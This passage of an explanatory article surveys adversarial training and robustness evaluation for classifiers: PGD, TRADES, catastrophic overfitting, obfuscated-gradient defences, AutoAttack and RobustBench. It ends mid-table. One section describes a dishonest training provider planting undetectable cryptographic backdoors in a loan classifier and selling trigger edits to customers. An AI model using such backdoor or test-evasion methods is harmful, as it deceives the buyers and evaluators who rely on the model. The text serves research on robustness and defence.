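# Adversarial training and whether its robustness can be trusted when someone else trains the model

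## What are adversarial examples, and what does a buyer of a robust model ask for?

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning model so that small malicious changes to an input do not change the model's answer. The trainer looks for changes that cause the model to make mistakes, then trains it on the changed inputs. Researchers devised the method because an ordinarily trained model can label nearly every photograph correctly and still give a confident wrong label to an adversarial example, an altered copy that a person cannot tell from the original.

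Many organisations send their data to a provider that trains a model for them. The provider may claim that adversarial training has made the model robust. Whether a buyer can rely on this claim depends on what "robust" means and which parts of the claim the buyer can test.

### Classifiers, budgets and robust accuracy

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. The input is a list of d numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture or the fields of a loan application. Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks, which pass the input through several layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the model's output on an example is from the correct label.

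A norm measures the size of a change to an input. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, and the ℓ0 "norm" counts how many coordinates changed. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change an attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. Work on images often uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets the attacker shift each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

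The usual definition of an adversarial example appears in Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. Take an input x that the classifier f labels correctly. An adversarial example for x is an input x* such that

f(x*) ≠ f(x) and ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε.

The definition assumes that no change within the budget alters the true label, so a person would still give x* the original label. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly under every allowed change.

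### Why small changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds the results and labels the input by the sign of the total. With weights (1, −2) and input (0.5, 0.1), the score is 1 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.3, so the label is positive. An attacker who can change each coordinate by at most 0.2 moves each one against the sign of its weight, taking 0.5 down to 0.3 and 0.1 up to 0.3. The score falls by 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6, to −0.3, and the label becomes negative.

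An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can shift a linear classifier's score by up to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example the sum is 3 and the score is 0.3, so it takes a budget of 0.1 to bring the score to zero, and any larger budget can change the predicted class. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for reversing a score's sign while keeping its size: each coordinate moves by twice the size of the score, divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Here that is 0.6 / 3 = 0.2, the change used in the example.

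The more coordinates an input has, the further an attacker can move the score with small changes. Suppose an input has 1,000 coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the weights are also +1 or −1, with signs unrelated to the input. Most of the terms cancel, and the score is typically about 32 in size, the square root of 1,000. An attacker who changes every coordinate by 0.04 can move the score by 1,000 × 0.04 = 40, which is enough to flip its sign for most such inputs. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and move the score by about 1.3.

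In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave this argument as the main explanation for adversarial examples and tested it on a linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of the ordinary images, but 99% after a worst-case change of 0.25 to each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argued that neural networks also behave nearly linearly, and showed a photograph that an image-recognition network labelled differently after each colour value shifted by about one step in 255.

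The linear argument does not fully explain adversarial examples in trained networks. A ReLU network, a common type, is made of many linear pieces, and the argument assumes that an input and its adversarial version lie on the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that, when this was tested, the two lay on different pieces, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. However, the effect of dimension does not depend on strict linearity. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel (2026) studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole picture, with random weights and a fixed number of layers. They proved that one step along the gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest, flips the answer with probability at least 0.95. For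 typical inputs, the step is shorter than the input itself by a factor of about √d, where d is the input's dimension. Because these networks are untrained, bad data and careless training cannot explain the weakness. The theorem does not show how training affects it.

### What a claim of robustness has to state

A budget is one part of a threat model, the statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) treat the threat model as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim that a model is robust. The attacker may want any error or one particular error. A company that screens software, for example, cares when malware passes as harmless, but may care little when harmless software is flagged as malware. A white-box attacker has the full model and its weights, while a black-box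 attacker can only send queries, or has even less access. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume a white-box attacker who knows the whole method, except perhaps for a small secret that is easy to replace, such as fresh random numbers for each answer.

The statement should also include computing effort, as *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that success rates from attacks with different goals or access measure different risks, so they can't be ranked on one scale.

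Norm budgets are a crude model of real attackers. A malware author, for example, can change as much of a program as he likes as long as it still works. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within a norm budget does not imply robustness against realistic attacks, but they argue that the budgets are still useful because a model that fails even this narrow test will almost certainly fail against realistic attacks.

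A budget can also be too large. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, described invariance-based adversarial examples, in which the input changes a great deal but the model's output barely changes. This is the reverse of the usual failure. They built a classifier on a network that can run backwards, from its final numbers to the picture that produced them. The classifier uses only some of those numbers, one for each label, and ignores the rest. They combined the label numbers from one picture with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second picture, but all 1,000 label scores were those of the first. A gradient-based version of the attack produced the same failure in an ordinary network that cannot run backwards.

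Tramèr and colleagues looked for such cases inside a norm budget. They took a digit classifier with a certificate, a mathematical proof that no allowed change alters the model's answer on a given input. The proof covered 87% of test images at a budget of 0.4 per pixel. They then altered images within that budget until people read a different digit. The model agreed with human labellers on 12% of the images altered by hand and 60% of those altered by an automated attack. The proof was correct, but a change of 0.4 per pixel is enough to turn some digits into others, and a model that keeps its original answer is then wrong. Finding a better measure of distance is not an easy fix, because Tramèr and colleagues also proved that building a measure that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A buyer therefore has to choose a budget that suits the task, and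 the largest one on offer may be the wrong choice.

### The bank and its loan classifier

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the buyer's position with the example of a bank that hires an outside firm, called Snoogle, to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank does not know whether Snoogle is honest.

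Accuracy is easy for the bank to check. It keeps back some labelled applications that Snoogle never sees, runs the classifier on them and counts the errors. Accuracy is an average over the applications that the bank expects to receive, and a random sample estimates an average well. If the model gets 95% of 1,000 such applications right, its true accuracy very probably lies within about 1.4 percentage points of 95%. This check would also make it hard for Snoogle to lie about accuracy.

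Robustness is a claim about the worst case near every input. Write h for the classifier, ℓ for the loss and Δ for a change to the input. The two quantities that the bank cares about are

- ordinary loss: the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over applications x with correct answers y;
- robust loss: the average, over the same applications, of the maximum of ℓ(h(x + Δ), y) over all allowed Δ.

The bank can estimate the average in both lines from a sample of applications, but it would have to find the maximum in the second line separately for each application. Trying every change is infeasible except for very small inputs. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and a budget of eight steps up or down leaves up to 17 choices for each, so the number of allowed changes can have more than 3,700 digits.

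Trying random changes is little better. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. In principle, a classifier could be wrong at points arbitrarily close to every input and still pass every random test. For example, a classifier that is wrong on exactly the rational numbers would pass, because a number drawn at random from an interval is irrational with probability 1.

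There is also a geometric reason, which applies to ordinary models. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that, for an input with d dimensions, a change in a random direction must be about √d times longer than the shortest change that flips the label, provided that the boundary between the labels is not too sharply curved. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, √d is about 388. An earlier analysis, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015), works through a linear example with 2,500 dimensions and finds that the random change must be at least 15 times longer. So if a bank adds random noise to its applications and no label changes, a far smaller, well-chosen change may still fool the model.

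An attacker can succeed even if he may search for the worst change only within a random 1% of the available dimensions. Fawzi and colleagues' result implies that he would then need a change about ten times the minimum length, which can still be too small to notice in a picture. Testers therefore have to search for damaging changes as an attacker would. If they find none, that does not prove to the bank that none exists.

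### Three ways the model can be wrong

A natural adversarial example arises from honest training, without anyone planting it, and anyone with enough access to the model may find it. Adversarial training targets this weakness.

Anyone who can tamper with the training data can poison it. A provider that follows every agreed step but trains on doctored records may still deliver a model with a planted error, which a particular trigger in the input sets off. The attacker must act before training and does not need to touch the model afterwards. But the doctored records are in the data, so the buyer has something to inspect. Goldwasser and colleagues note that existing statistical defences probably keep poisoning from being fully undetectable.

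Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a provider, Snoogle, that delivers a loan classifier to a bank and keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, Snoogle can slightly change any application so that the classifier reverses its decision. It could then sell a "profile-cleaning" service that tells customers which last digits of the requested amount to change to get the loan approved. In their constructions, which rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one, in senses they define precisely. Clean data doesn't prevent this, because the provider can plant some of these backdoors by tampering only with the random numbers used in training. A sound training method doesn't prevent it either. Even if the agreed algorithm always produced models free of adversarial examples, a dishonest provider could return a model that looks the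 same but has an adversarial example near every input.

The size of the change does not reveal the backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues calculate that a backdoor can work with changes far smaller than roughly √d, the distance within which high-dimensional geometry forces any non-trivial classifier to have adversarial examples. But some networks without backdoors also have adversarial examples much closer than that, as Daniely and Mehalel's result shows. If the bank finds a tiny change that flips a decision, it has found a fault, but it cannot tell from the size of the change whether Snoogle put the fault there.

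## How does adversarial training work?

Adversarial training aims to minimise the robust loss, which is the average of the worst loss near each input. For each batch of data, the trainer uses the model's gradients to search for a small change to each input that raises the loss, then trains the model on the altered inputs. The result depends heavily on how good that search is.

### The min-max objective

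Write θ for the model's weights, δ for a change to an input x with correct label y, and L for the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the trainer's problem as

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where E is the average over inputs and their labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem: with the weights fixed, find the change that does the most harm. The outer minimum is the trainer's problem: find weights for which even the worst change does little harm.

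If the trainer could bring this average close to zero, almost no input would have an adversarial example within the budget, whatever method an attacker used. This is a stronger goal than resisting a list of known attacks. But for a neural network, nobody knows how to solve either half of the problem exactly in reasonable time.

### The linear case has an exact answer

In a linear classifier with weights w, the inner maximum has a formula. Let the label y be +1 or −1 and the score be w·x + b, where b is a constant. The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the classifier is right. As in the earlier example, the worst change moves every coordinate by ε against the sign of its weight, so the smallest margin that an attacker can force is

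y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The loss rises as the margin falls, so the worst loss is simply the loss at this reduced margin. With the common logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), the trainer minimises

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

In the earlier example, the attack lowers the margin from 0.3 to −0.3, which raises the loss from 0.55 to 0.85. The trainer can minimise this formula by ordinary gradient descent, without searching for perturbations.

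Goodfellow and colleagues compared the formula with weight decay, a standard technique that adds a penalty for large weights to the loss. That penalty applies no matter how well the model does. In adversarial training, the term ε‖w‖₁ is inside the loss, so its effect fades once the model classifies an example with a wide margin. In their tests on neural networks that classify handwritten digits, adversarial training worked well with a budget of 0.25, but a weight penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on its training data.

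### Why the trainer can use the gradient at the worst perturbation

To improve the weights of a neural network, the trainer needs the gradient of the inner maximum, and the worst perturbation itself changes whenever the weights change. A theorem that John Danskin published in 1967 removes this difficulty. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

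∇φ(θ) = ∇L(θ, x + δ*, y),

where both gradients are with respect to the weights. The trainer can therefore find δ*, treat it as fixed and take an ordinary training step on the altered input. A small change in the weights may shift the worst perturbation slightly, but δ* is already at a maximum, so the shift has no first-order effect on the loss.

The theorem assumes that the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights and that the trainer has found the true maximum. Neither holds for neural networks in practice, because ReLU units put kinks in the loss and the search returns only a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem therefore does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. They also noted that a local maximum is the true maximum of some smaller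 region, so a step based on it still makes progress against that perturbation.

Training can stall completely if the search for the worst input stops at a bad enough local maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives a small example in which the loss at the starting weight is max(x′, 0)², for inputs x′ between −1 and 1. The loss is highest at x′ = 1 but zero for every negative x′. If the search stops at a negative x′, the gradient is zero and the weight doesn't change.

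A different problem arises when several perturbations tie for worst. Mądry and colleagues stated, as a corollary of the theorem, that stepping against the gradient at any one of them lowers the robust loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which such a step raises the robust loss at every learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains that this can happen because the right direction depends on all the tied perturbations.

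Training against only one of an input's worst perturbations can raise the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations of an input tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (1, −2) for the first perturbation and (1, 1) for the second. A trainer who has found only the first steps against its gradient, changing the weights by (−0.1, +0.2). The first loss falls by 0.5, but the second rises by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.1. Lowering only the first weight by 0.1 would have reduced both losses.

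Latorre and colleagues built a method that takes several perturbations into account. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it gained robustness faster than the usual method early in training. However, the usual method still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling step between layers. The researchers said current theory could not explain why. The usual weight update is therefore justified largely by its results in experiments.

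### PGD training, line by line

The usual search is projected gradient descent (PGD). Despite its name, it climbs the loss here. For each batch of training examples and an ℓ∞ budget ε, the trainer does the following:

1. Draw a starting perturbation δ for each example, with every coordinate random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input at x + δ. Keep only its signs, and move each coordinate of δ by a fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
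3. Project δ back into the budget: set any coordinate above ε to ε, and any below −ε to −ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the search has made N steps.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at x + δ, and update the weights to lower the loss.

Step 2 uses the gradient's signs because an ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately. If the loss were linear, the best attack would move every coordinate as far as the budget allows, as in the linear classifier. A network's loss is not linear, so PGD takes several short steps and computes a new gradient after each. For example, if the budget is 8, the step size is 2 and a coordinate's perturbation starts at 5, two upward steps take it to 7 and then 9, and the projection returns it to 8.

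The random start produces a different perturbation each time an example is used in training. Training passes over the data many times, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting the search within a batch. For CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. For MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. In both cases the steps add up to more than the budget, so the search can move from the original image to the edge of the allowed region and then along it.

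The search takes most of the computation. Each step needs a forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more. Seven-step training therefore needs about eight times the computation of ordinary training, which needs only one forward and backward pass per batch. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, timed one run through the CIFAR-10 training data with ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, at 3 seconds for ordinary training and 30 seconds for PGD training.

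### From one step to many

Adversarial training began with a much cheaper search. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes one full-sized step from the original input:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" describes training on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the altered input. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.25, this reduced the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on inputs with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, so the gain came from choosing perturbations that raise the loss.

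But Goodfellow and colleagues had tested the network with the same kind of attack they used in training. Mądry and colleagues showed how misleading such a test can be. They trained a wide network on FGSM examples from CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. It classified 95.1% of FGSM test examples correctly, compared with 90.3% of unaltered images, but its accuracy against PGD was 0.0%. The network had learned to handle only the very restricted kind of perturbation that a one-step attack produces.

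The same network did far better under attack when they trained it with PGD. It classified 45.8% of images correctly under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 3.5% after ordinary training, though its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. On MNIST, PGD training gave 98.8% accuracy on unaltered digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 random restarts. These were the best results at the time against such a broad set of attacks, and PGD training became the standard method as a result.

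Robust training also needs a larger network. The boundary between classes has to avoid a whole region around every training example, so it can be much more complicated than one that only separates the examples. Small networks that learned to classify digits well under ordinary training gave every image the same label after PGD training. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues made the layers ten times wider, which raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8% and accuracy on unaltered images from 79.4% to 87.3%.

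### TRADES

PGD training learns only from altered inputs, and it gives the trainer no direct way to choose between accuracy and robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began by splitting the robust error, the share of inputs that some allowed change makes the model get wrong, into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

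The natural error is the share of inputs the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the boundary where its answer changes.

They used a small example to show that the two parts can conflict. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always move an input across the nearest switch. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, but its robust error is also only 50%.

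Their method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ].

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second penalises any difference between the model's output on an input and its output on the worst nearby input x′. The weight β (1/λ in the original paper) sets the balance between the two terms. The second term doesn't contain the correct label, so the trainer can also apply it to unlabelled data. The search for x′ has to start from a tiny random change, because at x′ = x the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

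On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.3% to 81.7% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 26.5% to 50.6%. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% on unaltered images and 56.6% under attack. The model of Mądry and colleagues scored 47.0% under the same attack.

Later methods combine the same ingredients in other ways. In the table, L(x) and L(x + δ) are the losses on the original and the altered input, D measures the difference between the model's outputs on the two, and p is the probability the model gives to the correct label of x. MART is a later variant that puts more weight on inputs the model is likely to get wrong. Zhang, Wang and colleagues measured the times for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

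| Training method | Perturbation maximises | Weights minimise | Seconds per pass over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | no perturbation | L(x) | 3 |
| PGD | L(x + δ) | L(x + δ) | 30 |
| TRADES | D | L(x) + β·D | 25 |
| MART | L(x + δ) | L(x + δ) + β(1 − p)·D | 22 |

They also tested a hybrid that searches for perturbations as TRADES does but updates the weights as PGD training does. Under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, it scored 44.8%, compared with 46.3% for PGD training and 49.0% for TRADES. In this comparison, the advantage of TRADES came from its penalty term, since its way of choosing perturbations did not help by itself.

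### Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

Searching with many steps took ten times the computation of a single step, so researchers kept returning to single-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that FGSM training could work if the trainer started from a random point within the budget and took a step of 1.25ε. This needs two gradient computations per batch, one for the perturbation and one for the weights. After about 6 minutes of training on one graphics card, their CIFAR-10 model reached 45% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. On the same hardware, the original PGD code of Mądry and colleagues took 4,966 minutes for its full run.

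Most of that saving came from a faster learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic, which Wong and colleagues used alongside the single step. With the same improvements, 7-step PGD training reached 45% in 17.5 minutes, so the single step itself made training about three times faster. In longer runs, PGD training ended up more robust, at 50.7% after 69 minutes compared with 46.1% after 12 minutes for the single-step method.

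Single-step training can also fail completely. Wong and colleagues got 0.00% accuracy under PGD when they started from zero instead of a random point, and also when they kept the random start but raised the step to 2ε. Both models still classified more than 85% of unaltered images correctly, so a buyer who checked only that accuracy would have missed the failure. Wong and colleagues called it catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to PGD dropping to zero within a few epochs (passes over the data) while robustness to FGSM rises rapidly. In robust overfitting, by contrast, robustness declines gradually (*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, 2025).

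Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches, and in one run every 25. Accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, with most of the fall occurring in just 75 batches. Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11% while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. Over the same interval, the direction of the single-step attack went from closely matching PGD's to not matching it at all. The training attack had stopped working, so the network was in effect training on unaltered images.

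Pan then measured the training loss along a straight line from a running average of the weights, which was still robust, to the collapsed weights. The loss changed by at most 7.5%, but robustness to PGD fell by 69% to 77%. The training loss therefore did little to push the optimiser back towards the robust weights. A weak multi-step test can also miss the failure. Accuracy under a PGD attack with three steps of 2/255 rose to 86% while the 10-step attack was defeating the model. An honest provider could have this failure and still hand over a training log that looks normal.

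*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports an early sign of the collapse, in which a few training perturbations begin to lower the loss they should raise, and proposes a penalty that discourages this. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) treats the collapse as trigger overfitting and places it in the same framework as backdoor attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, though, the trigger comes from the trainer's own single-step attack, so nobody has to plant it.

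### What has changed in the recipe

Recent work keeps the min-max objective and mostly changes the training procedure around the search for adversarial examples. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than twenty methods using the same networks, training schedule and data. The shared recipe includes weight averaging, which keeps a running average of the weights during training, and label smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. Pan and Yao also save the version of the model that does best against a 10-step PGD attack on held-out images, since the last version may not be the most robust.

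Weight averaging, an older idea, raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training on CIFAR-10 from 44.3% to 50.5% and added about 1% to the training time. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 85.4% to 82.4%.

The better single-step methods have now nearly caught up. LIET reached 50.0% under AutoAttack in 2,605 seconds, compared with 7,027 seconds for PGD training with weight averaging. Researchers have tried to prevent catastrophic overfitting by adding more random noise before the step, starting from perturbations saved earlier in training, adapting the step size, and penalising gradients that change direction between nearby points. Some of these remedies use up much of the time that the single step saves. GradAlign, which uses the gradient penalty, took 5,612 seconds. Others remain unreliable. ELLE averaged 32% under AutoAttack over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage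 points.

Pan found that the running average of the weights often stays robust when the robustness of the current weights collapses, and used this as a safeguard. After each epoch, the trainer runs a 10-step PGD attack on held-out images and, if robustness has dropped sharply, resets the weights to their average. Pan's single-step method collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs without the safeguard and in none of four runs with it. Those four runs averaged 50.45% accuracy against AutoAttack. The reset does not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts with the weights. Detecting a collapse also requires a stronger attack than the one used in training, because the training loss does not reveal it.

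Outside such controlled comparisons, the leading models train on real images plus hundreds of millions made by generative models. Pan and Yao excluded generated data because so much of it can make training and test images less distinct, which may make robustness look better than it is.

### What a low training loss proves

The objective promises protection against every allowed change, but the trainer never computes the true inner maximum. For the perturbation δ′ that PGD finds,

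L(θ, x + δ′, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbations that its search finds, but the worst loss over all allowed perturbations can stay high. A low training loss therefore shows only that the model resists the perturbations the search found. To show that the model also resists the ones the search missed, the trainer would need an upper bound on the worst loss, which certification methods compute.

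Mądry and colleagues had some evidence that PGD finds perturbations nearly as harmful as the worst ones. For each of several images, they started the search from 100,000 random points. The searches ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were close together, with none much higher than the rest. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much worse perturbations than PGD does. They acknowledged that isolated points with a far higher loss might still exist, and a dishonest provider would want to plant such points.

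In very small networks, researchers can check how much the search missed. Wong and colleagues used an exact but slow method to calculate the robust accuracy of small digit classifiers at a budget of 0.1. The PGD-trained network classified 97.7% of images correctly under the PGD attack, but its exact robust accuracy was 96.7%. For the single-step network, the figures were 97.5% and 96.8%. The attack had so far missed adversarial examples for up to 1% of the images. The exact calculation was too large to finish in a reasonable time at 0.3, the budget used in training, or for networks trained on anything more complex than MNIST.

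## How much robustness does adversarial training deliver, and how is it measured?

With a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best adversarially trained models now classify about 74% of test images correctly under attack, up from about 44% in 2017. Both figures are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss adversarial examples. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas its designer has to show that no attack can succeed.

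### Defences that only obscured the gradient

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. A defence can therefore look robust if it makes the gradient useless, even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues called this effect obfuscated gradients. They looked for it in nine defences that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, all accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on it. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the threat model that each paper had stated.

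Some of these defences included a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Athalye and colleagues ran the real step to compute the model's output but replaced it with a similar smooth function to compute the gradient, a technique they named Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Other defences added randomness, for example by resizing and padding each picture by a random amount, so the gradient from a single random draw was misleading. Averaging the gradient over many draws solved that problem. The resizing defence's designers had measured 32.8% accuracy under their own strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". The averaged gradient reduced accuracy to 0.0%.

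Adding another defence to adversarial training can undo some of its benefit. Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The BPDA attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

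The two defences that did not obscure gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% accuracy for the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues and could not refute its published claims. Their gradient-based attacks did fool the model on many images, which suggests that the gradient still carried useful information. Mądry and colleagues had also run the checks that reveal an obscured gradient. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs:

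- attacks with one step do better than attacks with many steps;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks;
- an attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs;
- random changes fool the model where a gradient search finds nothing;
- a larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

None of these signs should appear if the search works well. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, and an attacker with no limit on how much it can change the picture can replace it entirely. A defence that shows none of the signs may still be obscuring its gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, criticised researchers for treating the list as a sufficient test, because it does not cover every case.

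### AutoAttack

Designers who choose the attacks on their own defence can easily choose weak ones or set them up badly. To avoid this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, combined four attacks into one test, AutoAttack, and fixed all the settings in advance:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size while raising the usual training loss.
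- APGD-DLR runs the same search on a different loss, which depends on the gaps between the model's label scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant does not change it.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that moves an input across the boundary between two labels.
- Square Attack changes randomly chosen square patches and keeps the changes that help. It needs only the model's outputs, so an obscured gradient does not stop it.

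An image counts as correct only if the model labels it correctly under all four attacks, so robust accuracy can be much lower than under any single attack. Suppose two attacks each fool a model on 40% of the images. Either attack alone would give a robust accuracy of 60%, but if they succeed on entirely different images, the two together would give 20%. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one of the four always worked well.

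Robustness scores usually fall when someone else runs the test. TRADES scored 56.6% under the attack in its own paper, but 53.08% on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack. Four other published defences on the leaderboard classify between 89% and 94% of unaltered images correctly, but less than 2% under AutoAttack.

### RobustBench and its rules

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up the RobustBench leaderboard so that researchers could compare defences under the same test. Its maintainers regard attacks tailored to a single defence as valuable but too slow to standardise, so they restrict which models can enter instead. Models must have gradients that are generally non-zero, give the same output every time for the same input, and run no optimisation loop while classifying. These rules exclude many of the designs that obscured gradients in 2018.

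The rules do not catch every case, so the leaderboard also has a column for the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. This column matters most for methods that add a component to a finished model. MeanSparse, for example, flattens small variations in a trained network's internal signals. It appeared to raise the leading CIFAR-10 model from 73.71% to 75.28%, but when testers used BPDA to get past the added component, accuracy fell to 73.10%, lower than without MeanSparse. The same thing happened on RobustBench's leaderboard for CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes. Another add-on, a neural ODE block, showed the second warning sign above, a black-box attack that beats a white-box one. Its apparent gain disappeared when testers attacked the original model and tried the resulting images on the modified one.

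| Original model and addition | Original model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 leader, MeanSparse | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another CIFAR-10 model, MeanSparse | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100 leader, MeanSparse | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| CIFAR-10 model from 2021, neural ODE block | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component made the model score higher on the standard test but lower under an attack designed for that component. A buyer should therefore ask for results from a tailored attack as well as an AutoAttack score, particularly if the provider has added anything to the model after training.

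### The scores today

In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the 8/255 budget listed 98 defended models, and the top one was from 2024. The table compares the leading scores with early ones, giving accuracy on unaltered images first and robust accuracy second. The early ℓ2 score comes from an older version of RobustBench, and the leading scores for ℓ2 and ImageNet come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). ImageNet is a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

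| Test | Early model | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
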